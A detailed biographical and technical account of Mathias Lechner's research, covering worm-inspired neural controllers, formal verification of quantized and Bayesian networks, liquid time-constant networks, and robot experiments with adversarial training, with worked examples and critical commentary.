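# Mathias Lechner: from TU Wien and IST Austria to MIT CSAIL and Liquid AI

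## Studies at TU Wien and the start of the collaborations, to 2018

Mathias Lechner is a computer scientist who trained in Austria and is now co-founder and chief technology officer of Liquid AI, a company that builds small AI models for phones, laptops and cars. He is also a research affiliate at CSAIL, the computer science and AI laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he works with the roboticist Daniela Rus. His research has followed two lines: proving mathematically that neural networks behave safely, and designing "liquid" neural networks, whose neurons change their speed of response with the input. The main dates are these:

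- **2016:** bachelor's degree at TU Wien, the Vienna University of Technology
- **2017:** master's degree at TU Wien
- **September 2018:** start at IST Austria, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (now ISTA), as a doctoral student of Thomas Henzinger
- **May 2022:** doctoral thesis
- **2023:** founding of Liquid AI

It is slightly unclear whether Lechner's two Vienna degrees are in Computer Science or Computer Engineering. His web page and Liquid AI's biography of him, *Mathias Lechner*, list Computer Science, but the author's note in his doctoral thesis, *Learning verifiable representations* (2022), lists Computer Engineering. The latter fits his master's thesis, which he wrote at TU Wien's Institute of Computer Engineering.

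### The master's thesis

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Data passes through layers of simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. A popular rule, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With inputs 1 and 3 and weights 2 and −0.5, the sum is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so a ReLU unit outputs 0.5. In the usual kind of training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers for many examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the average error. Deep networks have millions of weights, and no one can tell from them why the network made a particular decision.

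Lechner's early research used networks as controllers for robots. A controller works in a closed loop, where its outputs change the state it observes next, and this changes which mistakes matter. In his doctoral thesis, Lechner gives the example of a network that controls a car ten times a second. The network can miss another vehicle in one frame without harm if it detects the vehicle in the next. But if it consistently misses green cars, it will eventually crash, even if green cars are rare.

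In his 69-page master's thesis, *Brain-inspired neural control* (2017), Lechner tried three ways of building a small controller from simulated neurons. He wired some networks by hand from a set of standard connections between pairs of neurons, which he called design operators. He also retuned an existing biological circuit for a new task, and automatically cut down a fully connected network until only a minimal circuit remained. The test tasks were parallel parking with a small rover and moving an industrial robot arm. He reported that the hand-wired networks needed far fewer neurons than deep learning controllers for similar tasks, resisted noise, and worked in a way that could be verified. "Verified" seems to mean that a person can inspect the network and say what each neuron is for, which is much weaker than the proofs he later worked on.

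TU Wien's record of the thesis lists Ramin Hasani as the assistant. Hasani was then a doctoral student of Radu Grosu at the same institute, and later became Liquid AI's chief executive. In January 2018, TU Wien Informatics, the university's computer science faculty, named Lechner a "Distinguished Young Alumnus" for the thesis at the 25th Epilog, where it honours its best graduates.

### Retraining a worm's reflex

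The biological circuit came from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. Its 302 neurons and some 8,000 synapses let it control 96 muscles, sleep, and adapt its behaviour. In *Intelligence on the Edge*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hasani gave two reasons for choosing it. When he and Lechner began this research in 2015, *C. elegans* was the only animal whose entire nervous system scientists had mapped. The activity of its neurons also rises and falls smoothly rather than in spikes, so researchers can differentiate the equations that describe them and train the circuit with standard machine learning methods. The group did not use this second advantage in its early controllers, which it tuned by random search.

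The first joint paper was *Worm-level Control through Search-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lechner, Grosu and Hasani, November 2017). Its subject is the tap-withdrawal circuit, which makes the worm back away from a touch. The three kept the worm's wiring, added no cells and changed only the strengths of the connections, using reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). The retrained circuit learned to balance a pole on a moving base. This task resembles the reflex because the controller shifts the base in response to a tilt, much as the worm moves in response to a touch.

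TU Wien publicised this in *Worm Uploaded to a Computer and Trained to Balance a Pole*, and the news site Phys.org ran the story under the same title in February 2018. The headline overstates the result, since the simulation covered only a worm's reflex circuit. The university acknowledged that ordinary controllers also balance poles quite well. The result is still interesting because wiring that evolved for one job could do another after changes only to its connection strengths.

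In March 2018 Lechner, Hasani and Grosu used the same reflex circuit to park a real rover, in *Neuronal Circuit Policies*. In September 2018 Rus and her MIT colleague Alexander Amini joined Hasani, Lechner and others as co-authors of *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?*, an early paper from the collaboration with MIT. The parking circuit had 12 neurons, a number Hasani still uses when he describes it as able to parallel-park "a small car". According to TU Wien's *Artificial Intelligence*, a release from after Lechner's move to IST Austria, the vehicle was a rover robot that followed a pre-defined path into the space.

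### Controllers built from wiring rules

*Designing worm-inspired neural networks for interpretable robotic control* (Lechner, Hasani et al., 2019) brought the hand-wired networks of the master's thesis to a wider audience at the robotics conference ICRA in Montreal in May 2019. Lechner and Hasani contributed equally, and their co-authors included Grosu, Henzinger and the neurobiologist Manuel Zimmer of the University of Vienna.

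Each neuron in these networks follows a differential equation for its voltage V. With a single incoming synapse the equation is

C · dV/dt = ω_L (E_L − V) + ω g (E − V)

where C is the neuron's capacitance. The first term on the right is a leak that pulls the voltage back to its resting value E_L. The second pulls it towards E, which is high for an excitatory synapse and low for an inhibitory one. The factor g climbs from 0 to 1 as the sending neuron becomes more active. Collecting the terms in V gives the time constant, which measures how slowly the neuron responds: C / (ω_L + ω g). Take C = 1, ω_L = 1 and ω = 3. While the sender is silent the time constant is 1, and when the sender is fully active it falls to 1/4, so the neuron reacts four times as fast. This is the "liquid time constant" that later gave liquid neural networks their name.

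Six design operators connect such neurons in pairs. Excitation raises the receiving neuron's activity, inhibition lowers it, and coupling makes the activity of two neurons rise and fall together through an electrical link. In sequencing, one neuron activates after the other, and in selection, two neurons compete to be active. Conservation provides memory, in the simplest case by having a neuron excite itself. If that connection is strong, the neuron has two stable voltages, around −70 millivolts (inactive) and −20 (active), and stays near whichever one it was last pushed to. If the connection is too weak, only the resting voltage is stable and the neuron can't hold a memory.

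The wiring follows five rules, which start from a human description of the task:

1. Give every elementary movement its own command neuron, and link the command neurons according to how the movements relate: sequencing if one follows another, selection if they exclude each other.
2. Add an interneuron for each condition that should trigger a movement.
3. Work out which signals each condition depends on, and couple them to its interneuron.
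4. Assign one sensory neuron to each observed quantity, and connect it only to the pathways where that quantity matters.
5. Assign one motor neuron to each control action. Command neurons excite the motor neurons they need and inhibit the opposing ones.

The result lacks about 80% of the possible connections. A search algorithm then sets the strengths of the rest. It keeps a population of candidate settings, perturbs them at random, favours those that bring the robot closest to the desired behaviour, and repeats this until it stops finding improvements.

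For parking, the group used a Pioneer P3-AT rover and built three circuits. One drove the rover forward until a laser range signal indicated a free space. Another, with six command neurons for six movements, steered it along a reference path, and the third used sonar to stop it from backing into things. The arm, which had seven joints and a gripper, needed five command neurons in sequence to move to the object, grasp it, carry it, release it and return to rest. The evidence that the arm task succeeded is a video from Gazebo, a robot simulator, and the measured comparisons all concern parking.

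The path-following circuit has 39 neurons and 49 trainable parameters. Lechner and colleagues compared it with standard recurrent networks, meaning networks that carry information over from earlier inputs. A selection of the results follows, with errors as root mean squared deviation in thousandths:

| Network | Trainable parameters | Error, forward speed | Error, turning speed | Error, "finished" signal |
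|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm-inspired | 49 | reference | reference | reference |
| Time-delayed network, smallest | 943 | 8.9 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| LSTM, smallest | 968 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| NARX | 13,153 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| LSTM, largest | 102,928 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The paper concludes from this that the worm-inspired network is 19 times smaller than the smallest rival. The arithmetic is right (943 / 49 ≈ 19), but the table does not compare how well the networks park. The group trained the standard networks to copy the worm-inspired network's outputs, which is why that network has no error of its own. It also tried no standard network with fewer than 943 parameters, and a smaller one might have copied the outputs tolerably too. Much of the 49-parameter network's ability to park comes from its wiring, which people drew by hand after splitting the manoeuvre into six movements. That is a good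 way to build a controller, but it means the comparison is not a like-for-like test of how much a network can learn per parameter.

The noise results are more persuasive. When the group added random noise to the sensory neurons, the noise shrank as it passed through the layers, and the rover still followed a decent path even when the noise was as large as the signal. In the standard networks, the noise passed straight through and distorted the outputs. The group's explanation is that each neuron's capacitance presumably smooths out fast fluctuations.

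### The introductions, and the turn to proof

In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, Lechner credits Grosu, his co-author on the worm papers, with convincing him to do a doctorate and introducing him to Henzinger, Rus and many of his other collaborators. He thanks Henzinger for teaching him to phrase research questions precisely, and Rus for believing in his abilities early on and showing him how to run long projects. He also mentions talking through ideas with Amini on drives to MIT's autonomous driving test track.

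Hasani is Lechner's long-term collaborator, who in Lechner's words "shares my research vision". In his 2020 doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, Hasani thanks Lechner for "thousands of hours of research collaborations" and calls him a business partner, three years before Liquid AI was founded. Đorđe Žikelić, a colleague at IST Austria, began working with Lechner later, on proofs. Lechner writes that his own thesis would not have been possible in its final form without Žikelić. Of the 32 items in ISTA's list of Lechner's publications, at least 14 include Hasani's name and 10 include Žikelić's, but none includes both.

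In September 2018 Lechner moved to Henzinger's group, where he began working on formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a stated requirement for every permitted input. For example, a one-neuron network might compute 2x − 1, replace negative results with zero, and be required never to output more than 1 for any x between 0 and 1. Testing it at 0, 0.5 and 1 gives 0, 0 and 1, which all meet the requirement, but infinitely many inputs remain untested. A proof covers all of them. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 1.

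Tracking ranges like this is fast, but it can be too cautious. Suppose a network computes x − x by two separate routes, each carrying a value between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but the ranges alone show only that it lies between −1 and 1. Exact methods avoid this by translating the network and the requirement into constraints, which a solver then checks. They take more computing time, since the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks and so no known method is fast in every case.

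Researchers often try to prove that a network resists adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, although the network's answer changes. Lechner's thesis gives an example from a robot controlled by hand gestures. The network classifies the original camera image as "stop" with 98.7% confidence, but after a faint, carefully computed change to the pixels, it classifies the image as "speed up" with 99.9% confidence. The parking experiments used random noise, and a network that withstands random noise may still fail when an attacker chooses the change. To verify robustness, researchers set a limit on the size of the change and prove that no change within that limit alters the answer.

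Many networks are also quantized after training, which means that their numbers are stored and computed as low-precision integers, often with 8 bits, to save memory and energy. On an older chip generation that Lechner uses for illustration, multiplying two 8-bit integers takes about 0.2 picojoules, while multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes about 4. The text model in Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) has 1.7 billion parameters and fits in about 1 gigabyte at 4 bits each, instead of 3.4 gigabytes at 16 bits each. But rounding can change what a network does. If a controller stops a robot whenever 0.34 times its input reaches 1, an input of 3 gives 1.02 and the robot stops. If the weight is rounded to 0.3, the same input gives 0.9 and the robot keeps driving. A proof about the original network may therefore not hold for the rounded one, and Lechner worked on this problem in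 his doctorate.

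## Proving neural networks safe: the doctorate and the work with Žikelić, 2018 to 2023

In Henzinger's group, Lechner first worked on the rounding problem. His doctoral thesis begins with that problem and ends with controllers whose weights are random. A chapter in between, on adversarial training for robots, comes from his work with Rus.

### Rounded networks

A quantized network keeps a fixed number of binary places after the point. With two places it can store only multiples of 1/4, and with F places only multiples of 1/2^F. The chip stores each value as an integer 2^F times as large and updates a neuron as follows:

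x̄ᵢ = clamp( b̄ᵢ + trunc( Σⱼ w̄ᵢⱼ x̄ⱼ / 2^F ) )

The bars mark stored integers, w̄ᵢⱼ is the weight on input x̄ⱼ, and b̄ᵢ is a constant called the bias. "Trunc" drops the fractional part. "Clamp" replaces negative results with 0 and lowers results above a fixed cap to that cap.

More places do not steadily make a network safer. A small example in the thesis has two outputs, and the larger one decides the class. Output B copies the input. Output A ignores the input and comes from a chain of calculations that ends differently at each precision:

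| Step | 3 places (exact here) | 2 places | 1 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Subtract from 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 8 (output A) | 3 | 2 | 4 |

All three versions put the input 3/2 in class A. If an attacker can change that input by up to 1, output B can reach 5/2, which exceeds output A only in the two-place version, where A is 2. The network is therefore robust with one or three places but vulnerable with two, so proofs of robustness for one and three places would not reliably show whether it is robust with two.

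In 2020 Lechner, Henzinger and Mirco Giacobbe published the first complete method for verifying quantized networks. Given enough time, a complete method always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Like other exact methods, this one relies on a solver, but its constraints form one logical formula over bits. The formula joins three conditions: the input lies in the permitted range, every neuron follows the update rule exactly, and the output breaks the requirement. Any bits that satisfy all three give a counterexample that works on the network as the chip runs it. If the solver shows there are none, the requirement holds.

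The group sped up the checks by changing the order of the additions. Chips add up a neuron's inputs one after another, as in ((a + b) + c) + d. The group instead split each sum in half repeatedly, as in (a + b) + (c + d), which gives the same result. With the usual order, the solver, Boolector, took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes per check at 6 bits and ran out of time at 7 or more. With the balanced order, it took 18 minutes at 6 bits, 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 and almost 9 hours at 10. Three other solvers failed even at 6 bits.

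The test network, which recognises handwritten digits, had 890 neurons, but 784 of these were the pixels of the image and only the other 106 computed anything. The attacks were also small, since each pixel could change by one or two of its 256 grey levels.

For 244 images, Lechner compared the exact answers with those of Reluplex, a verifier that ignores rounding. At 6 bits, Reluplex missed a vulnerability in 25% of cases. Most of these misses seem to reflect lost accuracy, because the 6-bit network misclassified 26.6% of the images before any attack and the comparison appears to count those as vulnerable. The 10-bit results are cleaner evidence. They differ from Reluplex's on about one image in each direction, so mismatches are rare at this precision but do occur.

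The same method can check requirements other than robustness. One network predicted students' maths scores from synthetic data, and the solver searched for the largest possible gap between two students who differed only in gender. That gap rose from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 at 6 bits, but ordinary testing would have missed the change because the average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points.

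### Why rounding makes proofs harder

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić then proved in 2021 that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones, such as verifying ordinary ReLU networks, but nobody has proved this.

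The proof turns a puzzle known to be hard into a verification question. The puzzle is to decide whether a statement like "for every x there is a y such that for every z..." is true, where each variable is either true or false. With k "for every" variables, there are 2^k cases. The proof packs all of them into one neuron whose value is 2^k bits long, one bit per case. Writing down the length 2^k takes only about k bits, so the description of the network stays short.

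This is a limited explanation of what happens in practice. Real networks use values of about 8 bits, and at a fixed width like that a counterexample is short and quick to check. The proof also allows requirements that combine the bits of long numbers, and Lechner acknowledges that most real requirements don't need this.

The same paper made the solver much faster. Its method first tracks ranges through the network, which shows that many neurons can never go below zero or above the cap, so the formula doesn't need to distinguish those cases. The method also gives each number only the bits it needs and reuses multiplications, for example by shifting 3x one binary place to get 6x. On a 6-bit digit classifier, the median time per finished check fell from 147 minutes to 0.1. A newer search engine inside Boolector cut the median to 47 minutes by itself, and nearly all of the remaining gain came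 from removing unneeded cases. Without that step, the solver finished 88 of 391 checks instead of 318. Dropping either of the other two techniques reduced the total by only two or three.

A different approach is to train networks that are easy to verify. In interval bound propagation, the training algorithm passes a range of inputs through the network and penalises the worst output that the range allows. Quantization-aware training simulates rounding while the network learns. Lechner proposed combining the two in his thesis, and in a 2023 paper at the AI conference AAAI, he and his colleagues used the combination to train quantized networks with certified robustness.

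### Controllers with random weights

Žikelić and Lechner shared first authorship of the work on Bayesian neural networks, which they published in 2021 with Henzinger and Krishnendu Chatterjee, another professor at the institute. Such a network draws its weights from probability distributions, so its outputs vary more where it has seen little data. That is useful for a robot, but the distributions are usually Gaussian and have no upper or lower limit, so any action, however dangerous, has some small probability. Earlier methods estimated this probability by sampling, and only over a limited time. Lechner argues that even a 99.9% safety guarantee is not enough for a vehicle if millions are on the road.

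The group solved this by restricting the weights. Suppose a controller draws a weight w at every step, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and moves a system from x to (1 − w)x. The system starts with x between −0.6 and 0.6, and it is unsafe if x goes above 1.2 or below −1.2. A draw of w = 4 would take x = 0.5 to −1.5, which is unsafe. But if w stays between 0 and 2, x can't move further from zero, so a system that starts between −1 and 1 always stays there. The interval from 0 to 2 is a safe weight set, and the states from −1 to 1 form an invariant set. The controller discards draws outside the safe weight set, about one in 20, and draws again.

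For a neural controller no one can read off such a set by hand, so two programs search for it in a loop:

1. A learner trains a second small network to separate safe states from unsafe ones. The states it labels as safe are the proposed invariant set.
2. A verifier uses a constraint solver to look for a starting state outside the set, an unsafe state inside it, or a step that leaves it under some permitted choice of weights.
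3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, it goes into the training data and the learner tries again. If none exists, the set is a proof of safety for unlimited time.

The programs then widen the permitted weight intervals and repeat the search. The table gives the widest intervals they could verify, in standard deviations (σ) either side of the mean, and the time taken:

| Task | Random weights from the second layer on | All weights random |
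|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 2σ, 760 s | 0.5σ, 96 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2σ, 40 s | 1.5σ, 877 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2σ, 154 s | 1.5σ, 225 s |

Without retraining on the counterexamples, the method proved only one of these six cases, the linear system with all weights random, and only to 0.2σ.

The controllers were tiny, with two or three inputs and 16 hidden neurons. The verifier also needed exact equations of motion made of straight-line pieces, so the group replaced the pendulum's sine curve with an approximation. The restriction on the weights means that the proof covers a noticeably narrower controller than the trained one. With random weights from the second layer on, the pendulum controller has 17 random values, and in more than half of all draws at least one lies beyond 2σ.

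### Systems with random disturbances

An invariant set of this kind requires that the current state and the action fully determine the next state. Gusts of wind or uneven ground break that assumption. Lechner and Žikelić, again with Chatterjee and Henzinger, addressed this problem in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (AAAI 2022), where the controller is an ordinary network and the environment is random.

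The certificate is a function V, itself a neural network, that assigns a non-negative number to every state. Outside a target region, V must fall on average by at least a fixed amount at every step. It may rise on a particular step, but because it can't go below zero, the system must eventually reach the target. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale.

Suppose a system moves from x to 0.5x + noise, where the noise has an average size of 0.1, and V is the distance from zero, |x|. After one step the average of V is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1, so V falls by an average of at least 0.5|x| − 0.1. This drop is at least 0.1 whenever |x| is at least 0.4. From x = 2, the system therefore gets within 0.4 of zero in at most 2 / 0.1 = 20 steps on average.

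A computer can't check every state individually, but it can check a grid of points and bound how much V changes between them. The checks are independent, so a graphics processor (GPU) can run many at once. Lechner describes the paper's algorithm as inherently parallel.

In October 2022 the group extended the idea to reach-avoid requirements, where a system must reach a target without first entering an unsafe region. Suppose V is at most 1 at the start, at least 20 in the unsafe region, and falls on average along the way. A non-negative quantity that never rises on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of climbing from 1 to 20, so the system reaches its target safely with at least 95% probability. Proving 99% requires V to be at least 100 in the unsafe region. This guarantee is weaker than the certainty of the Bayesian work, but certainty is often impossible when the disturbances have no limit.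 The bound is proved rather than estimated from samples, and it covers unlimited time.

According to Lechner's web page, he and Žikelić received ISTA's Outstanding Scientific Achievement Award in 2023 for their work on proving safety in stochastic machine learning systems. Žikelić is now at Singapore Management University.

### A sceptical outlook, tested against 2026

Lechner had just spent four years on verification, but he was sceptical about it. In the last chapter of the thesis he writes that practical adoption "remains sparse" because the methods do not scale and because it is hard to train networks that are both accurate and robust. He predicts that verification will remain "a pure research area without much practical significance" unless researchers solve both problems. He does not expect faster computers to be enough, because the networks in use grow too. He expects the most important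 new methods to be those designed for GPUs and similar chips, which the solvers in his thesis could not use.

The prediction about GPUs has held up well. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 10 of 13 tools in the field's main contest ran on machines with GPUs, including the top eight. A year earlier, four of seven did, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN won both contests. It quickly computes upper and lower bounds for the whole network on a GPU, and if these are too loose for a proof, it splits the problem into cases and computes bounds for each.

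Scale is still a problem. The networks in the 2025 contest ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the largest, an image classifier, is a poor guide to what tools can prove because some of its tasks alter only a single pixel. The contest's vision transformers are a better guide, since most large language models are also transformers. The vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, little more than the 52,650 in Lechner's 2021 digit classifier. The text model in Liquid AI's LFM3 is over 22,000 times as large.

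The transformers also illustrate the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Kaulen and colleagues report that the benchmark's designers reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible and trained the networks to resist attacks. The resulting networks classify about 60% and 62% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Lechner writes in his thesis that ordinary training easily exceeds 96% there. The networks are too inaccurate to deploy, though some of the loss must come from their small size rather than from the training for robustness.

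Progress on controllers has been similar. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 closed-loop tasks, the same tasks as the year before. One task is to check whether a car with a cruise controller of five layers of 20 neurons avoids a collision for five seconds after the car in front brakes. This network is larger than Lechner and Žikelić's, but their proofs covered unlimited time. The main contest has since added their kind of problem, and its 2025 edition included neural safety certificates with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

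All this supports Lechner's forecast so far. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem", and Sasaki and colleagues write that the methods can't yet handle the very large networks used in many real applications. Industry has shown some interest, with Collins Aerospace contributing a benchmark on predicting when aircraft parts will wear out. But researchers write the contest reports, and they write about research tools, so the reports are only indirect evidence about adoption.

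Rounding, the first problem Lechner worked on in his doctorate, also still causes trouble. Earlier contests allowed for it by accepting counterexamples that slightly broke a requirement's limits, so one tool could "prove" a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the limits exactly. A tool still gets full points if its output misses by no more than 0.0001, but such a result no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because borderline cases can still depend on how a particular machine rounds.

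The field has made the most progress on Lechner's proposals for how it should organise itself. He complained that papers were scattered across half a dozen research communities with different terminology, and that reviewers valued novelty over careful replication. He wanted shared benchmarks, like the ImageNet contest that had transformed computer vision, and separate conference tracks for reproducing earlier results. He described VNN-COMP at the time as being at an early stage. It now has common file formats and hardware, and since 2026 anyone has been able to run a public copy of its evaluation system. In 2025 it also began to publish reviewed papers on the competing tools and benchmarks, which gives researchers some credit for useful work that isn't new.

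## Robots and liquid neural networks: the work with MIT, 2019 to 2025

Lechner worked with Rus's robotics group throughout his doctorate and kept a link to it after co-founding Liquid AI. CSAIL's page on him, last updated in February 2024, lists him as a research affiliate in her Distributed Robotics Laboratory. It is less clear when he joined MIT. Hasani says on the podcast Digital Disruption that he and Lechner joined together in 2017, but Lechner started his doctorate in Austria in 2018, and papers he published in 2020 and 2021 list him at IST Austria. So 2017 probably marks the start of a collaboration, with visits, rather than a job. His listed affiliation had changed to CSAIL by the final version of Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*.

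### Liquid time-constant networks

The worm-inspired controllers of 2019 already had neurons whose speed depended on the input, but people wired them by hand and a random search set the connection strengths. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, turned the idea into a general-purpose network that standard training methods can adjust. Each neuron follows the equation

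dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) x + f A

Here x is the neuron's state and τ is its time constant when it receives no signal. A small neural network computes f from the current inputs and the states of the other neurons. A is a learned constant. As in the 2019 equation, the neuron's state is pulled towards two values, here zero and A.

The number multiplying x sets the neuron's speed, so the effective time constant is 1 / (1/τ + f), or τ / (1 + τf). With τ = 1 second, the effective time constant is 1 second when f = 0 and 0.2 seconds when f = 4. The group proved that the effective time constant stays within a fixed range, and that the state can't leave a range set by zero and the values of A. This is useful in a robot because an extreme sensor reading can't make the network's state grow without limit.

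A computer has to solve such equations in small steps, and simple methods can fail badly. Suppose τ = 1, f stays at 4, A = 1 and x starts at 0. The state should settle at 0.8. The simplest solver multiplies the current rate of change by the step size. With steps of half a second it gives 2, then −1, then 3.5, and moves further from the answer each time. The group's own solver uses

x_new = (x + Δt f A) / (1 + Δt (1/τ + f))

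where Δt is the step size. It gives 0.57, then 0.73, and approaches 0.8.

The group compared liquid networks with four other kinds of recurrent network on seven prediction tasks:

| Task | Measure | Liquid | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand gestures | accuracy | 69.6% | 68.3% |
| Room occupancy | accuracy | 94.6% | 94.5% |
| Traffic | error (lower is better) | 0.099 | 0.169 |
| Ozone levels | F1 score (higher is better) | 0.302 | 0.284 |
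| Human activity | accuracy | 95.7% | 97.3% |
| Handwritten digits, read in sequence | accuracy | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| Power use | error (lower is better) | 0.642 | 0.586 |

Hasani and colleagues describe improvements of 5% to 70% in the four tasks that the liquid network won. Its gains over the best competing model in each task are more modest. Only the traffic gain is large, and occupancy is effectively a tie.

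They also argue that liquid networks are more expressive, meaning that they can produce a wider range of behaviour. To measure this, they fed a circle into networks with random weights and recorded the path that the neurons' states traced. The liquid networks usually traced longer and more complicated paths. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a survey, ranks liquid networks above networks with fixed time constants but below general neural ODEs, in which a neural network sets dx/dt without restrictions. The two rankings are compatible. The liquid equation is a special case of the unrestricted form, so it can't do anything that the unrestricted form can't, whereas the circle test measures how much complexity a network of a given size produces.

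This complexity required more computation. With one common type of neuron, the solver averaged 81 steps per input for the liquid network, 4 for a network with fixed time constants and fewer than 1 for a neural ODE. Hasani and colleagues also acknowledge that liquid networks are not the obvious choice for tasks with long-term dependencies, because the training signal fades over long sequences.

### Driving with 19 neurons

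The best-known result of the collaboration is *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, which Lechner, Hasani and colleagues published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2020. It describes a network that steers a car from camera images using 19 liquid neurons, sparsely connected in a pattern like that of a worm's nervous system.

As Hasani explains to Digital Disruption, the 19 neurons work with a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the picture to detect features such as edges. The complete system has about 75,000 trainable parameters, nearly all of them in the convolutional part. The claim that 19 neurons can drive a car is therefore true only of the last stage, which turns a short summary of the image into a steering command. The complete system is still small compared with an ordinary convolutional network that Lechner later used for a similar lane-keeping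 task, which had 440,000 parameters.

The word "auditable" in the title refers to the hope that people can check how such a small controller decides. In *Liquid Neural Networks*, a recorded talk at MIT, Hasani and Rus (2021) present two pieces of evidence. The first is a set of attention maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a decision. The
 maps for the 19-neuron system highlighted the road ahead, while those for an ordinary convolutional network highlighted mainly the sides of the road and changed considerably when a little noise was added to the image. The second is a liquid neuron whose time constant came to vary with the steering angle without being programmed to. From results like these, Hasani argues that liquid networks capture the "true causal structure" of a task.

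That conclusion goes further than the maps allow. An attention map shows which pixels are influential but not what the network does with them, and the edges of a road do matter for staying on it. A better test of causation would change one part of the scene at a time and check that the steering responds only when it should. The audit also focuses on the 19 neurons, while most of the parameters are in the convolutional part. Even if each neuron has a clear role, a mistake in the convolutional part would give the neurons a plausible but wrong summary. This kind of inspection can help engineers find faults but can't rule them out.

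### A formula instead of a solver

The main obstacle to larger liquid networks was the computation needed to solve their equations step by step. If f stays constant, the equation has an exact solution and no steps are needed. In the earlier example with τ = 1, f = 4 and A = 1, the state after t seconds is 0.8 × (1 − e^(−5t)), so a single calculation gives 0.73 after half a second. But in a real network, f changes with the inputs and the states, so this formula doesn't apply.

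In *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2022), Hasani, Lechner and colleagues derived an approximate solution and built a new network from it:

x(t) = σ(−f t) g + (1 − σ(−f t)) h

Here f, g and h are the outputs of three learned networks, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If f is positive, the state moves from a mixture of g and h towards h over time, and a larger f makes it move faster. This keeps the adjustable speed, but the result is a new network modelled on the liquid equation and doesn't solve it exactly.

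The group reported that the network trained and ran 10 to 100,000 times as fast as versions that need a solver. According to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, it is as accurate as the original liquid network and needs much less computation. *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) reports that it needs about as much computation as LSTMs, a long-established kind of recurrent network. Hasani told Digital Disruption that the group's paper on the network led the founders to think about starting a company, because it suggested that they could build liquid networks with billions of parameters. According to Liquid AI, Lechner and Hasani received an HPC Innovation Excellence Award from Hyperion Research in 2022 for their work on liquid networks.

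In 2023 the group tested both versions on drones in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (Science Robotics), with Makram Chahine as first author and Lechner as a co-author. The networks learned to fly towards a target from recordings of human-controlled flights. The group then tested them in different scenery, for example in another season or outside the forest where it had collected the training data. Of the networks it compared, only the liquid ones, with or without a solver, remained reliable in the new scenery.

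This is better evidence than an attention map, because it measures what the drone does when irrelevant parts of the scene change. It is uncertain how far the result generalises. As a drone approaches a target, the target moves smoothly across the camera image, which suits a network designed for continuous time. Text consists of separate words, so there is no obvious reason to expect the same advantage in a language model.

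### Adversarial training makes worse robots

Lechner's work on robustness with Rus produced a less welcome result. Adversarial training, a standard defence against adversarial examples, adjusts a network to reduce its error on the worst small change an attack can find for each training image. Researchers already knew that this lowers accuracy on normal images. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) examined how this loss of accuracy affects robots.

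They distinguished three kinds of error:

- **Transient:** the network makes an isolated mistake among similar inputs that it handles correctly.
- **Systematic:** the error is spread evenly over all inputs.
- **Conditional:** mistakes are concentrated in particular situations.

An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these kinds of error, and their consequences depend on the robot. Even a transient error can be serious, for example if it makes a robot arm drop a heavy object.

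The first test used a wheeled robot that people switch on and off with hand gestures. The group trained its image classifier normally, and then against attacks that changed each colour value by up to one or two of 256 levels. In seven real-world scenarios, the normal network and the one trained against one-level attacks each misclassified two gestures. The network trained against two-level attacks misclassified 18, spread across all seven scenarios, which suggests transient errors.

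Once active, the robot follows its operator using a laser scanner that measures 541 distances. The group generalised adversarial training to cover whole regions of possible scans, rather than only small changes to known examples. The network must never drive the robot forward if the scan showed something within 20 centimetres ahead. The group enforced this rule with interval bound propagation, the range-tracking method from Lechner's verification work, which provided a proof that the network obeyed it. The robot completed all seven test routes with the normally trained network, but only five, four and none with networks trained under three increasingly strict versions of the rule.

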